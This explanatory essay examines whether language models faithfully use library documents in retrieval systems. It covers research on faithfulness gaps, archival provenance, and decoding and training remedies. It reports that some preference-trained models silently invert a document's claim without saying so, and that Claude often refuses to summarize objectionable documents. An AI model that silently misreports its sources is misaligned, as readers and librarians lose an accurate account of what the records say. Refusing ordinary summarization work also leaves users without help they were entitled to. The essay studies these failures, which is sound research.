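The average gap was about zero on contested political, moral and scientific questions, 16.8 points on plain facts and mathematics, and 30.7 points on the categories that safety training covers, such as health misinformation and prejudice against social groups. So the models misreported documents that contradicted something they had firmly learned, rather than controversial documents in general.

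Larger models usually had larger gaps. Llama 3.1's was 7.2 points with 8 billion weights and 26.1 with 70 billion. But size matters less than this comparison suggests, as two other model families show. For these, Zahraei and colleagues could test versions from before and after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better:

| Model | Gap after training on example answers | Gap after preference training |
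|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion weights | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion weights | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion weights | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion weights | 12.3 | 24.7 |

The larger Tulu model's gap was slightly smaller than the smaller model's before preference training and larger afterwards. Size may amplify the effect of post-training, but it didn't produce the gap by itself in this model family.

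The cause is less clear than the timing. The team suggests that preference data marks faithful summaries of objectionable documents as the worse answer. However, when they scored fixed examples with the reward model for Tulu 3 (a program that predicts which answer people would prefer), it gave the faithful answer the higher score in 78.6% of pairs on safety topics and 97.4% on contested questions. The reward model therefore still encourages faithfulness on safety topics, but more weakly.

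They also removed the safety examples and repeated Tulu's post-training on an 8-billion-weight model. Faithfulness on safety topics improved by 7.5 points after preference training, but the overall gap shrank only from 21.8 points to 20.2, partly because the model became a little less faithful on facts and mathematics. Safety examples are one cause of the gap, but probably not the main one overall. Changing the preference pairs had a bigger effect. When the researchers marked faithful summaries as the better answers and repeated only preference training, the gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7.

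### Silent inversion

An unfaithful summary can be obvious, as when the model refuses, or hidden. In a silent inversion, the model reports the opposite of what the document states without indicating the change. In a silent inversion of the vaccine document, for example, the model would report that a large study had confirmed that vaccines do not alter DNA.

When summarizing disagreeable safety documents, the larger Tulu model inverted 6.2% of them before preference training and 46.9% afterwards. The share it summarized faithfully fell from 90.9% to 36.3%. Hedging, such as changing "confirmed" to "claims", rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%, so most of the new failures were ones a reader can't see.

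Other models failed differently. On the same documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 46.6% of the time and inverted the claim 1.3% of the time. Its gap is the largest in the study, but a user who gets a refusal at least knows to open the document. Ranking models by the size of the gap would make Claude look slightly worse than Tulu, even though Tulu's errors are more dangerous for a library.

Summaries are probably not the only problem. When Zahraei and colleagues instead asked the models with downloadable weights a question about each document, the average gap on safety topics was 30.6 points. The gap was 33.0 points when they asked whether the document supported the claim and gave three fixed choices.

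Real documents produced a milder result. The team had seven models summarize 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation. Depending on the model, 37.2% to 45.7% of direct summaries were unfaithful, but only two of all 4,592 responses, including those in which the models reasoned first, were silent inversions. Most of the failures were hedges, and some of these seem harmless, since "the writer claims" fairly describes an assertion in a Reddit post. The high rates of inversion come from invented documents that present false claims and are written as if by a research institution, and a curated collection shouldn't contain many of those.

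Instructing models to report only what the document states, without adding knowledge or opinion, had mixed results. It raised GPT-4o's rate of faithful summaries of disagreeable documents from 78.6% to 96.1%, but Claude's only from 66.7% to 75.5%, and the rate for one version of Google's Gemma 3 fell from 86.7% to 80.1%. Without the instruction, Gemma had often reported a document's claim and then added a note that it was false. The instruction ruled out the note, and the model apparently began to change the claim instead.

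### When the document is false

Many of these overrides do correct falsehoods. Vaccines don't alter human DNA, so a reader of the inverted summary ends up with a true belief about them. If the aim is to keep people from being misled, the model seems to have done well.

But the reader also ends up with a false belief about the document. Suppose a historian asks the library's chatbot what an old pamphlet claimed about vaccines. An accurate answer would report the pamphlet's false claim. The inverted summary would hide the falsehood the historian is studying. It would also hide mistakes from the librarians, who can't correct a bad record if the chatbot reports that it is fine.

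The model can report a source's false claim without changing it and add that the evidence is against it, which Zahraei and colleagues count as faithful. They also limit their argument to requests for what a source states. If somebody asks whether to drink bleach, the model should warn them, whatever the document recommends.

Another reason to reject the reply is that an override is a correction only if the model is right. This matters most for curated collections, which people build partly because models are sometimes confidently wrong. A model that changes whatever contradicts its training would also change the record that could have corrected it. One of the false documents in the study reports a proof that P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science. If somebody did prove it, a model trained before the proof could reject a true report for much the same reason.

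The experiments didn't directly test true documents against false beliefs, but there is some evidence that a model can wrongly doubt true documents. When the team asked Claude to reason before summarizing, the share of faithful summaries of claims it should have accepted fell from 99.0% to 42.4%. Claude often treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment. An institutional tone and an unusual claim seem to have been enough to make it suspicious, and many documents in a library have both.

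### Familiar and invented documents

*MemoReason* complicates the explanation that has seemed to hold so far, that training shapes answers by making the model's own answer outweigh the supplied text. The researchers took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten invented versions of every article by replacing the names, dates and numbers.

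The replacements had to follow rules that kept the text consistent. If an article reported fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the new numbers had to add up too. The questions changed along with the articles. One question was how many years passed between the liberation of Velanthor, an invented place, in 1938 and the formation of its Sovereign Pact Stability Council in 1949. A model can find the answer, 11, using only the article and subtraction.

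All nine models did worse on the invented versions, with drops of between 1.3 and 5.3 percentage points over all the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%, which means its errors rose by more than three-quarters. The largest drop among many comparisons was 15.7 points, for a small OLMo model on questions that required inference without arithmetic or dates. The margin of error for that drop runs from 6.5 to 24.8 points.

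On questions that needed reasoning, the models gave the answer to the original question in only about 1% to 3% of their failures. If memory had simply overridden the text, the wrong answers should have been those original answers.

The invented names may have given the models nothing to remember, so the researchers kept the real names in the articles given to four models and changed only the numbers and dates. These models still gave the original answer in only about 2% to 3% of their failures. In another test, the researchers replaced only some of the names and numbers, mixing familiar facts with invented ones. Most models were least accurate when half to four-fifths of the items were new, and their accuracy rose by less than a point when everything was new. A conflict with memory could explain that dip, but the dip is very small.

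These results seem hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' findings. Evidence bypass is a share of the questions that the model first got right, while *MemoReason*'s figure is a share of its failures, but converting evidence bypass into a share of failures doesn't remove the difference. In the edited scientific papers, the old answer made up at least 18% of the student's errors before distillation and 31% after it.

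The length of the documents may explain some of this. The Wikipedia introductions average about 2,300 characters, so there is little text to search for the relevant sentence. A scientific paper can run to many pages, and a small model that misses the changed sentence may fall back on its earlier preference. The papers also had only one fact changed, so the rest of the text still matched a familiar piece of research.

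A more likely explanation for the drop in *MemoReason* is that memory helps with familiar documents. A model that already knows the story of the Apollo programme can keep track of its people and dates more easily, and may know some answers before it starts reading. Replacing everything removes this help. The researchers don't claim to have found the mechanism. For one OLMo model, the drop was no larger on articles full of frequently mentioned names than on the others, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation.

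Extra reasoning didn't close the gap either. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has adjustable reasoning effort, the drop was 3.1 points at the lowest setting and about 4.4 at the other two. The difference between settings could be due to chance.

This supports the second view in a different way, because training affects how well a model reads even when nothing in its memory conflicts with the document. A test on famous subjects will probably make the library's chatbot look better than it is. Most theses are about things that the training text hardly mentions, so they are more like the articles about Velanthor than the ones about Apollo. The resulting errors are seldom the old answers, so a librarian who checks only for old answers will miss nearly all of the errors.

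## The case that curation moves the judgement from the model to the curator

The first two views assume that somebody can tell which document is right. A librarian can do this for the year of Kalai's dissertation by checking the title page. It is harder for a question like why the people of a valley lost their land, when most of the surviving documents come from the office that took it.

On the third view, a collection can't take the judgement out of an answer like that. The answer already depends on what text the developers trained the model on and which answers they rewarded. Once the model is given documents, the answer also depends on who wrote them, who kept them, and who chose them for the collection. These choices don't fully replace the developers' choices, since training still affects how a model reads. But a library can write its choices down so that outsiders can dispute them,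 which few people can do with a model's weights.

### The argument that no collection is neutral

For much of the twentieth century, archivists described themselves as impartial keepers of whatever records came to them. Schwartz and Cook (2002), in *Archives, Records, and Power*, called this a professional myth. People make records for their own purposes, and archivists then keep a tiny fraction of them, so every decision to keep one is a judgement about what matters. Schwartz and Cook also cite research showing that First World War records were later altered to make generals look less responsible for the slaughter on the Western Front.

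They argued that people can question a power once they recognize it, and can hold whoever has it to account. They didn't conclude that archives are useless.

The curator's choice of documents matters most when people with different interests left different accounts, or when only one side left any. It matters less for a fact like Einstein's birthday, which even a biased collection can give correctly.

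### What archivists keep track of

Archivists' main protection against a misleading document is its provenance, the record of who created it, why, and who has held it since. To preserve provenance, they keep each creator's records together and separate from everyone else's. This rule is known by its French name, *respect des fonds*. A fonds is all the records that a person or organization accumulated in the course of its work. According to the Society of American Archivists' dictionary, the French official Natalis de Wailly set out the rule in an 1841 circular.

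Before that, French archivists had often rearranged records by subject, which separates a letter from the other letters that explain why somebody wrote it. The Society of American Archivists, in *Describing Archives* (2020), still advises against grouping records by subject because it often loses information about who created them and how.

The International Council on Archives' *ISAD(G)* (2000), a standard for describing records, defines a "collection" as an artificial assemblage that someone put together around a common characteristic, without regard to provenance. Many curated collections for language models would fit that definition. Their curators may check every document carefully and still separate it from the papers it was kept with.

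A related rule is to preserve original order, the sequence in which the creator kept the records. If a colonial office filed a petition about land under "police matters", the filing is evidence of how officials saw the petitioners. The rule has weakened because offices rearrange their papers and electronic files move constantly. The Society of American Archivists now treats order as one kind of context among several.

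Chain of custody is the succession of people and offices that have held a record since its creation. According to the Society of American Archivists' *chain of custody* entry, the English archivist Hilary Jenkinson thought a record almost certainly authentic if the chain was unbroken. But an authentic record is only one that is what it appears to be, so an authentic report can still contain a lie.

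Appraisal is the decision about which records to keep and which to discard. The US National Archives (2007) lets agencies destroy most records eventually, even most of those that document citizens' rights or officials' actions. Its staff consider together how useful the records might be for research, whether the information exists elsewhere, and how important the office that produced them was. They don't use a points system, and cost should matter only in marginal cases. The public can object to disposal plans. *What Gets Shredded?* (PolicyRisk, 2026) reports that the National Archives invited comments on agencies' latest plans in January 2026. The National Archives can also reopen an old decision if there is strong evidence against it.

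Archivists put much of this information in a finding aid, a guide that tells readers what a group of records contains and where it came from. The Society of American Archivists also expects archivists to describe their own interventions and to be clear about what they don't know.

### Missing records

Even a perfect guide can only describe the records that survive. Archivists call a gap left by absent or distorted records an "archival silence", whether or not anyone intended it. Carter's *Of Things Said and Unsaid* gives the example of Native North American groups that passed on their history orally. Archives built around written documents often didn't recognize these accounts as records.

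Records about a group can also come almost entirely from people who had power over it. Historians of American slavery rely partly on bills of sale and auction notices. Facing History & Ourselves' *The Problem of Archival Silences* points out that these documents were created to run the system of slavery. They contain a lot about prices and owners but very little about what the enslaved people thought.

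The anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot, quoted in the Society of American Archivists' entry on *archival silence*, listed four moments when silences can enter history: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to build a narrative, and when they decide what the past means. RAG has rough counterparts to all four. Somebody writes a document, a curator selects it, software retrieves a few passages, and the model turns them into an answer. A careful curator has the most control over which documents are selected.

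A historian who reads a whole file may notice that the villagers' side is missing, but someone who asks a chatbot a question usually gets a fluent answer whether or not the collection includes that side.

### A colonial official's report

Suppose the library acquires the papers of a colonial district office and adds them to its chatbot's collection. (The office and everyone in it are invented.) In 1907 the district officer, Hale, leased a valley to a planting company. After complaints, the governor asked him to explain, and in 1908 Hale sent a report of about 8,000 tokens. More than halfway through, he wrote, "The people left the upper valley of their own accord. The land had lain idle for years."

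The next item in the file is a petition in which villagers describe the police burning their houses. The item after that is a bill from the police for removing 40 households.

First, the software splits the report into short passages, which make searches more precise, as *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) notes. The standard RAG system that researchers used for comparison in *IntrAgent* (2026) had passages of 500 tokens, overlapping by 50. With these settings, each passage starts 450 tokens after the last, and Hale's report becomes 18 passages. His name, his position and the governor's request are in the first. The claim about the valley is in the twelfth, and the overlap adds only a sentence or two from the eleventh. **Author and purpose are already gone.**

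Next, the software indexes the passages by meaning. Passage 12 is now grouped with other passages about land and the valley, whoever wrote them, and a reader no longer sees the petition right after it. This resembles the subject arrangement that French archivists abandoned, but it does less damage because the original file stays unchanged. If the library stores a reference to that file with each passage, a reader can return to it.

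Then somebody asks, "Why did the people leave the upper valley?" Hale's sentence ranks high because it nearly repeats the question. The villagers' petition may rank much lower because it uses their own name for the place and describes burned houses. The system in *IntrAgent* passed only the top three passages to the model. If Hale repeated his claim in two annual reports, all three passages could be his.

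Without the official's name on them, these passages look like three sources that agree. Suppose a historian starts with even odds and thinks an official would be three times as likely to make this claim if it were true as if it were false. Three independent officials making the claim would raise the odds to 27 to 1. One official repeating it would raise them only to about 3 to 1, and probably less if he had a lease to defend.

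Finally, the model answers: "The people left the upper valley voluntarily. The land had been unused for years." This presents Hale's claim to the governor as fact. The answer would pass a test of context faithfulness, and a citation would lead to a real document that supports it. The model probably learned very little about such an obscure place in training, so it would have no prior knowledge that conflicts with the claim. On the first view, documents work best under these conditions, but here they lead the model to state an error confidently.

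### What would have to travel with the passage

To prevent this, the library would need to attach some of the missing context to passage 12:

| Information | Example | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Box 14, file 3, item 2, passage 12 of 18 | To find the full report |
| Author and role | Hale, the district officer who granted the lease | To see that he had an interest |
| Date | March 1908, about events in 1907 | To know how soon afterwards he wrote |
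| Recipient and purpose | The governor, in reply to complaints | To see that he was defending himself |
| Neighbouring records | Item 3, villagers' petition; item 4, police bill | To find the evidence against him |
| Custody | District office until 1960, then the national archive; item 5 missing on arrival | To judge whether someone removed papers |
| Selection | Library copied official files only; no interviews with villagers' families | To know whose accounts are missing |
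| Source of this description | A named librarian, using the lease register | To check or dispute it |

A basic catalogue entry wouldn't contain all of this. The International Council on Archives lists 26 elements of description but considers only six essential for exchanging descriptions between countries: reference code, title, creator, date, extent and level of description. In the American standard, custody, appraisal and related records are optional. A library could meet either minimum and leave out the lease, the missing item and the petition.

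Even good archival descriptions can fail when software splits the documents. Dublin Core, an organization that maintains metadata standards, explains in its summary of *ISAD(G)* that archivists avoid repetition by recording shared information once, at the highest level it applies to. The entry for Hale's report may therefore omit facts about his office because they are in the entry for the whole fonds. Software would have to copy those facts to every passage. The work might be affordable partly because one good description of the office could serve thousands of passages.

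Anthropic's method adds a line or two of context to each passage, which could carry the most important facts. "From Hale's report to the governor defending a lease he had granted" would be enough to change how a reader takes the claim. However, developers usually write these additions to improve search, which is the purpose given in the *IntrAgent* prompt. *ConTra* (2026) trains a model to write the added text and scores each attempt by how well the passage then matches a training question. Naming the valley would probably raise that score, but mentioning Hale's motive might not.

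Context from a single document also can't reveal the petition. *Cross-Document Topic-Aligned Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes combining text on the same topic from several documents into one new passage. That could put the villagers' account beside Hale's, but it could also blend the two into a paragraph with no clear author, so each statement would have to stay attributed to its source.

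With all the information, a model could answer that Hale, who had leased out the land, reported a voluntary departure, while a petition in the same file describes the police burning houses. A model can use such labels only if the library keeps them, and it may not use them even then.

### Jo and Gebru's proposal

Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, argued that machine learning should borrow archives' methods for collecting training data. Developers often gathered whatever was easy to find online. Archivists usually start with a mission statement that sets out what they want to document before they look for material.

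They give the example of the Hoover archives at Stanford, where committees set the mission and a more detailed collecting policy. Professional staff then judge whether a group of records fits the policy, how rare it is, whether its provenance is authentic, and whether future readers will value it. During processing, they can still discard individual documents as irrelevant or too private. Archivists keep a record of these decisions, and they can lose their membership for a serious breach of their profession's code of ethics.

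Jo and Gebru compared this with WebText, the eight million documents that OpenAI collected to train GPT-2. OpenAI took pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three more upvotes than downvotes. This made Reddit's users the appraisers, and in the United States they were more likely than other people to be young, male and urban. Jo and Gebru drafted a mission statement that would have made these limits clear. They also proposed a second dataset of American English from people who rarely write online. Staff would visit rural and immigrant communities and record oral histories for it.

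They offered no experiment to show that a model trained this way would behave better. Their case relies on the archives' experience and is stronger on accountability than on accuracy. It may also apply better to reference collections than to training data, because a RAG system can show which passages it used. A reader who objects to Hale's report can find out who added it and ask them to add the petition.

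Later work on archives and AI gives the proposal some support. *Archives and AI* (Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 53 publications, names the use of recordkeeping principles for AI's own data as an emerging trend. This suggests interest in the methods but doesn't show that they work.

### Can the methods scale?

One reason for doubt comes from the same survey, in which Colavizza and colleagues found that the growth of digital records was making manual appraisal less and less feasible even for archives. Archivists therefore need software to help them select records, and then have to check its decisions. *AI in Archival Science* (Shinde, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes new digital records adding to existing paper backlogs. Jo and Gebru acknowledged the cost of staff and documentation, and suggested that institutions share it.

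For training data, the objection is very strong. At one minute per document, an archivist working 1,800 hours a year would need about 74 years to go through WebText, which is small by current standards. A reference collection can be much smaller. If the library has 20,000 theses, one archivist spending ten minutes on each would finish in less than two years. Ten minutes is enough to record a thesis's author, date and purpose, but not to check its argument. The library would also need to keep paying for corrections and new material.

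### Archives have excluded people too

A harder objection is that archives themselves have a poor record of curation. Jo and Gebru note that archives traditionally concentrated on governments and social elites, and began to document other people's lives in earnest only after the rise of social history in the 1960s. Lockwood (1990), in *Imponderable Matters*, found that the US National Archives still relied mainly on appraisal guidance from 1956, despite some twenty years of new work in women's and African American history.

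The objection also applies to the principle of provenance. The New York Public Library's *Defining Archival Principles* traces it partly to colonialism and acknowledges that the principle favours people with the money and power to own records. In the example, keeping the district office's papers together preserves the evidence about Hale but makes the villagers a minor part of his archive, where they appear only as petitioners.

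One response is to let communities collect and describe their own records. Jo and Gebru recommend this, although they report criticism that quality falls as more people contribute. This approach also depends on people wanting to take part. Carter points out that some groups deliberately keep their records out of archives to use what power they have. A library that tried to fill every gap would override that choice.

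Jo and Gebru also admit that selective collecting gives archivists a great deal of power, but argue that this power is spread more widely when several people work under written rules than when one engineer compiles a dataset. That seems right, as long as those people don't all overlook the same things. A committee of Hale's colleagues, for example, could have followed every rule and still thrown away the petition.

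Archival methods make some kinds of unfairness easier to find, but they don't guarantee a fair collection. If the library logs its decisions, a critic can see that it rejected the planting company's accounts and ask why. The log won't list testimony that nobody wrote down, unless a librarian notices the gap and adds a note.

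## Can the document be made to win over the model's memory?

A chatbot may still answer from memory even when a library has chosen its records well and its search has found the right one. Developers should be able to correct this if it is an engineering problem, but if it is a fixed consequence of training, some learned errors will persist whatever the document says. Researchers have tried to get models to follow the document by adjusting their internal parts, their instructions, the way they pick words, and their training.

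### Copying heads and memory heads

A language model is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. One part contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier words in the prompt to the position where the model is about to write. The other, the feed-forward part, processes each position separately and seems to hold much of the model's factual memory. The model adds up the outputs of all these parts and turns the total into a score for every possible next word, so a researcher can calculate how much any one head raises or lowers a particular word's score.

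In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) did this with questions about capital cities. They gave Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 1.4 billion weights, a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked it for the capital of Poland. One of its 384 heads, which they called a memory head, consistently favoured the remembered answer, Warsaw. Another, an in-context head, favoured London.

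They then multiplied the memory head's output by −0.7, which turns its push towards Warsaw into a slightly weaker push away from it. They chose that number using 100 prompts that the model had answered from memory, and 86% of those answers changed to the city in the prompt. Across all 62,992 combinations of country and false capital, the share of answers that came from the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share from memory fell from 43% to 4%.

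Before the change, Pythia answered from memory more often when its training text mentioned the country a lot. Afterwards, the number of mentions made no difference, which is some of the best evidence that engineers can adjust how strongly a model relies on its memory.

But the same adjustment failed on a set of facts about other subjects. Answers from the prompt and from memory both became less common, and more answers matched neither. The memory head mostly promotes geographical words, so turning it down seems to have suppressed geographical knowledge rather than memory in general.

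### What the heads suppress

Conversely, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tried to make memory win. Their prompts stated a false claim, such as that Google developed the iPhone, and then gave the model the same sentence to complete. The attention heads that helped the true answer, Apple, did so mainly by lowering the score of "Google". Multiplying two attention values by five in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, raised the share of true answers from 4% to about 50%. Changing three values in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to about 50%.

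*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that these heads discourage copying from the prompt, whether the copied statement is true or false. The team repeated the experiment and confirmed that strengthening the heads changes the answers. Then they replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one. If the heads suppressed only false statements, strengthening them would have done no harm here. But when the team strengthened them tenfold, both models gave the true answer less than 70% of the time, although it was in the prompt.

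Some of the apparent recall was copying. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the right answer, as "Apple A5" contains "Apple". With the heads strengthened, GPT-2 gave the right answer to 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. The heads' effects also depended on the topic. One head in Pythia-6.9B favoured the prompt's answer on questions about places and the remembered answer on questions about languages.

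Campregher and colleagues didn't rerun the experiment on capital cities, so their work doesn't overturn its 86% figure. But their results make it unlikely that an engineer could turn down a single attention head to make a model favor a library's records over its memory on every subject.

### Copying is easier to induce than recall

A broader control may exist in the model's overall internal state. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, looked for one using 7,642 examples covering 27 kinds of fact. They put a false answer either in a sentence that answered the question or in an irrelevant one, and took the difference in the model's average internal state between the two cases. Adding a multiple of this difference to the model's state as it reads pushes it towards recalling from memory, and subtracting a multiple pushes it towards copying from the text.

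A multiple of 3 was enough to induce copying. It worked at several positions in the prompt and hardly affected the fluency of the output. Restoring recall took a multiple of 30, which worked only at the position of the false answer and made the text noticeably less fluent. Although copying was easier to induce, it didn't always have the higher success rate. On one set of questions, the best result for Gemma2-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, was 34% for copying and 66% for recall.

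This asymmetry is encouraging for a library, which wants the document to override the model's memory. However, the copying test used sentences that didn't answer the question, such as a statement that official logs include an entry for Dublin. A model that answers "Dublin" after reading this is copying a word, whereas a library needs its chatbot to use the evidence in a passage.

All of these experiments used small models, with fewer than 7 billion weights, and short, artificial prompts. They show that researchers can shift how much a model relies on a document rather than its memory without changing its weights, but not that anyone can do this safely in a commercial chatbot.

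### Strict prompts

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to use only the supplied documents. This may be the only remedy available to a library that rents a finished chatbot. In the Zahraei study, such an instruction helped GPT-4o a lot and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a little, but made one version of Gemma less faithful to the documents.

A strict prompt can also leave much of the problem unsolved. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, told four models with 7 to 13 billion weights to answer "using only the references listed above". One of their tests, NQ-Swap, replaces the answer in a passage with another name, as Longpre and colleagues did with Germany and Taiwan. On that test, the models gave the passage's answer only 36% to 47% of the time. The prompt clearly wasn't enough, though it may have helped,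 which the test can't show because it didn't include a looser prompt for comparison.

### Context-aware decoding

Another remedy changes how the model picks each word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding, which compares the model's scores with and without the document and exaggerates the difference:

P(y) = softmax[(1 + α) × z(y | q, c) − α × z(y | q)]

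Here y is a possible next word, q is the question, c is the document and z is the model's score for the word. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The number α sets the strength of the effect, and α = 0 gives the ordinary method.

Suppose the only possible answers to the question about Kalai's dissertation are 2001, which is in the record, and 2002, which is in the model's memory. With invented probabilities and α = 1, the result is:

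| | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the record | 10% | 90% |
| With the record | 40% | 60% |
| With context-aware decoding | 80% | 20% |

The record raises the odds of 2001 sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3, which isn't enough to change the answer. Context-aware decoding applies the sixfold increase a second time, which makes the odds 4:1 in favour of 2001.

The method made summaries more faithful in four families of models (OPT, GPT, LLaMA and FLAN-T5) without further training. For LLaMA, Shi and colleagues report a 14.3% gain on measures of factual accuracy. They found the method particularly effective when the document contradicted the model's memory.

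The method can do harm when the document and the memory agree. Suppose the model already gives 2001 a probability of 98%. The record confirms that year but also mentions that the library catalogued the thesis in 2002, so the probability of 2001 falls to 85%. With ordinary decoding, the model would still answer 2001. Context-aware decoding amplifies the drop, cutting the probability to about 40%, and the model answers 2002.

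### Detecting a conflict first

Newer methods try to avoid this harm by intervening only where needed. DCRD, from Zhou and colleagues, first predicts whether the document and the model's memory conflict. A small classifier makes this prediction from how the model divides its attention between the document and the words it has already written. If the classifier predicts no conflict, the model answers as usual. Otherwise, the model uses a form of context-aware decoding whose strength varies from word to word.

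The table gives the results for Llama3-8B. Natural Questions uses the original passages, while NQ-Swap uses the same kind of question but swaps the answers in the passages. AdaCAD, an earlier method, adjusts α according to how much the document changes the model's probabilities.

| Method | TriviaQA, original passages | Natural Questions, original passages | NQ-Swap, swapped answers |
|---|---|---|---|
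| Ordinary | 88.6% | 67.4% | 47.2% |
| Context-aware decoding | 55.8% | 51.0% | 56.0% |
| AdaCAD | 86.3% | 65.2% | 58.3% |
| DCRD | 88.0% | 73.4% | 65.3% |

Context-aware decoding gained almost 9 points on the swapped passages but lost 33 on TriviaQA. DCRD gained 18 points on the swapped passages and lost less than one on TriviaQA. Across the four models, DCRD's gains on NQ-Swap ranged from 12.7 to 29.1 points. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, also from 2026, is another attempt to prevent such losses.

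Much of DCRD's success depends on the classifier, which was right 84.7% of the time in a test with Llama2-7B. When the researchers replaced its predictions with coin flips, DCRD's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 71.5%. But the classifier predicts only whether the document and the memory disagree, not which is right. When it predicts a conflict, DCRD favours the document even if the document is wrong.

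### Training for faithfulness

Developers can also train a model to follow documents. In preference training for faithfulness, such as Context-DPO, they show the model pairs of answers and mark the one that follows the document as better. Similar training with summaries roughly halved the faithfulness gap in the Zahraei study.

In a related approach, *SPARK* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights that control how much each feed-forward part contributes. They can reduce a part's contribution almost to zero or nearly double it, and the adjustment changes with every word. In training, the model writes several answers to each question, and the reward favours those that match the reference answer and have the right format.

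Compared with ordinary retrieval, this raised Qwen3-1.7B's average F1 score across six sets of questions from 56.0 to 67.0. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Qwen3-8B's average rose only from 75.1 to 75.9.

F1 penalizes extra words, so some of the improvement comes from learning to answer briefly. Li and colleagues tested the rewards separately on three of the sets, and there the format reward alone accounts for more than half of the smaller model's gain. The larger model gained less than a point in total, nearly all of it after they added the reward for faithfulness. Either the larger model already used its documents fairly well, or this kind of training helps less as models get larger.

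One clear advantage of *SPARK*'s training over retraining all the weights is that the model kept more of its general knowledge. Qwen3-1.7B lost 1.2 points on a general knowledge test, compared with 5.1 after full retraining.

### Fine-tuning on conflicts

Most remedies so far push the model towards the document. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, trained models to use right passages and resist wrong ones. In their method, TRACE, the model first debates each training question: it answers with a passage in front of it, a stronger model criticizes the answer, and a third model decides when the debate ends. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong answers from the debate less probable.

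This sort of training can make a model stop too early, writing "First" instead of "First Lady of the United States", so TRACE includes a penalty for unfinished answers.

The table shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that matched the true answer. The first two columns cover simple factual questions, and the last covers medical questions with mostly irrelevant passages. CK-PLUG adjusts word probabilities to change how much the model relies on the document or its memory.

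| Method | Right passage | Wrong passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 31.7% | 32.3% | 64.5% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 74.4% | 11.3% | 62.2% |
| CK-PLUG | 78.7% | 7.9% | 55.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.7% | 22.0% | 66.6% |
| TRACE | 86.9% | 37.5% | 69.1% |

TRACE also improved Llama3.1-8B, from 76.4% to 91.9% when given correct passages and from 24.9% to 44.9% when given wrong ones. The debate added little. Over six tests with Qwen, TRACE averaged 65.5% with the debate and 62.8% without it, compared with about 40% for ordinary retrieval. Most of the benefit seems to come from practising on conflicts and learning which answers to avoid.

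TRACE was less impressive when useful passages were mixed with distracting ones, which is closer to what a library's search returns. It still beat ordinary retrieval but sometimes did worse than other training methods.

A more unusual approach is to put each passage into the weights as well as the prompt. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained a small set of add-on weights for every passage. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on 2025 news too recent for it to have learned. It got 70% of the questions right with the text alone, 20% with the add-on weights alone, and 77% with both. All three models they tried also followed edited documents best when given both.

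But the add-on weights take up about 6.7 megabytes per passage for a model with 1.5 billion weights, so 20,000 passages would need about 135 gigabytes. They also make a reference collection harder to correct, which removes one of its main attractions. After changing a line of text, a librarian must have the add-on weights for that passage retrained.

### Obedience and resistance

A model that relies more on documents will usually repeat more of their mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly 11% of the time when given a wrong passage and 32% of the time with no passage. CK-PLUG made it rely more on the passage, which raised accuracy by about 4 points when the passage was right and lowered it by about 3 when the passage was wrong.

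The usual tests can hide this drawback. NQ-Swap counts an answer as correct if it matches the swapped passage, which is normally false. DCRD's 18-point gain for Llama3-8B therefore means the model repeated false statements 18 points more often. If the library's record of Kalai's dissertation contained a typo, a model with DCRD would be more likely to repeat it.

The trade-off doesn't always hold. TRACE did better with both right and wrong passages, while CK-PLUG made Llama3.1-8B worse with both. But a method can avoid the trade-off only if the model has some way of telling right passages from wrong ones. Context-aware decoding makes no such distinction and amplifies a document's effect whether the document is true or false.

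### What a good collection changes

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly from memory. Suppose also that the search always finds a passage that answers the question, and that errors in the collection are unrelated to errors in the model's memory. The number of right answers then depends on how many of the passages contain errors:

| Passages with errors | Document always wins | Memory always wins | Perfect choice between them |
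|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 800 | 998 |
| 10% | 900 | 800 | 980 |
| 30% | 700 | 800 | 940 |

Following the document improves accuracy whenever the collection has a lower error rate than the model. It helps especially on subjects the model has learned little about, such as obscure theses. Even a carefully checked collection may add little on facts the model almost never gets wrong, such as the capital of France.

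Adaptive methods aim for the last column by adjusting the balance between document and memory from case to case. DCRD adjusts to signs of conflict, *SPARK* adjusts to the model's internal state, and TRACE trains the model to choose the better source. With 10% errors in the collection, perfect choices would add 80 right answers to the total from always following the document. With 1% errors, they would add only eight, and an adaptive method could easily lose more than that. The document would be right and the memory wrong on 198 questions, so wrongly rejecting the document on just 5% of them would lose about ten answers.

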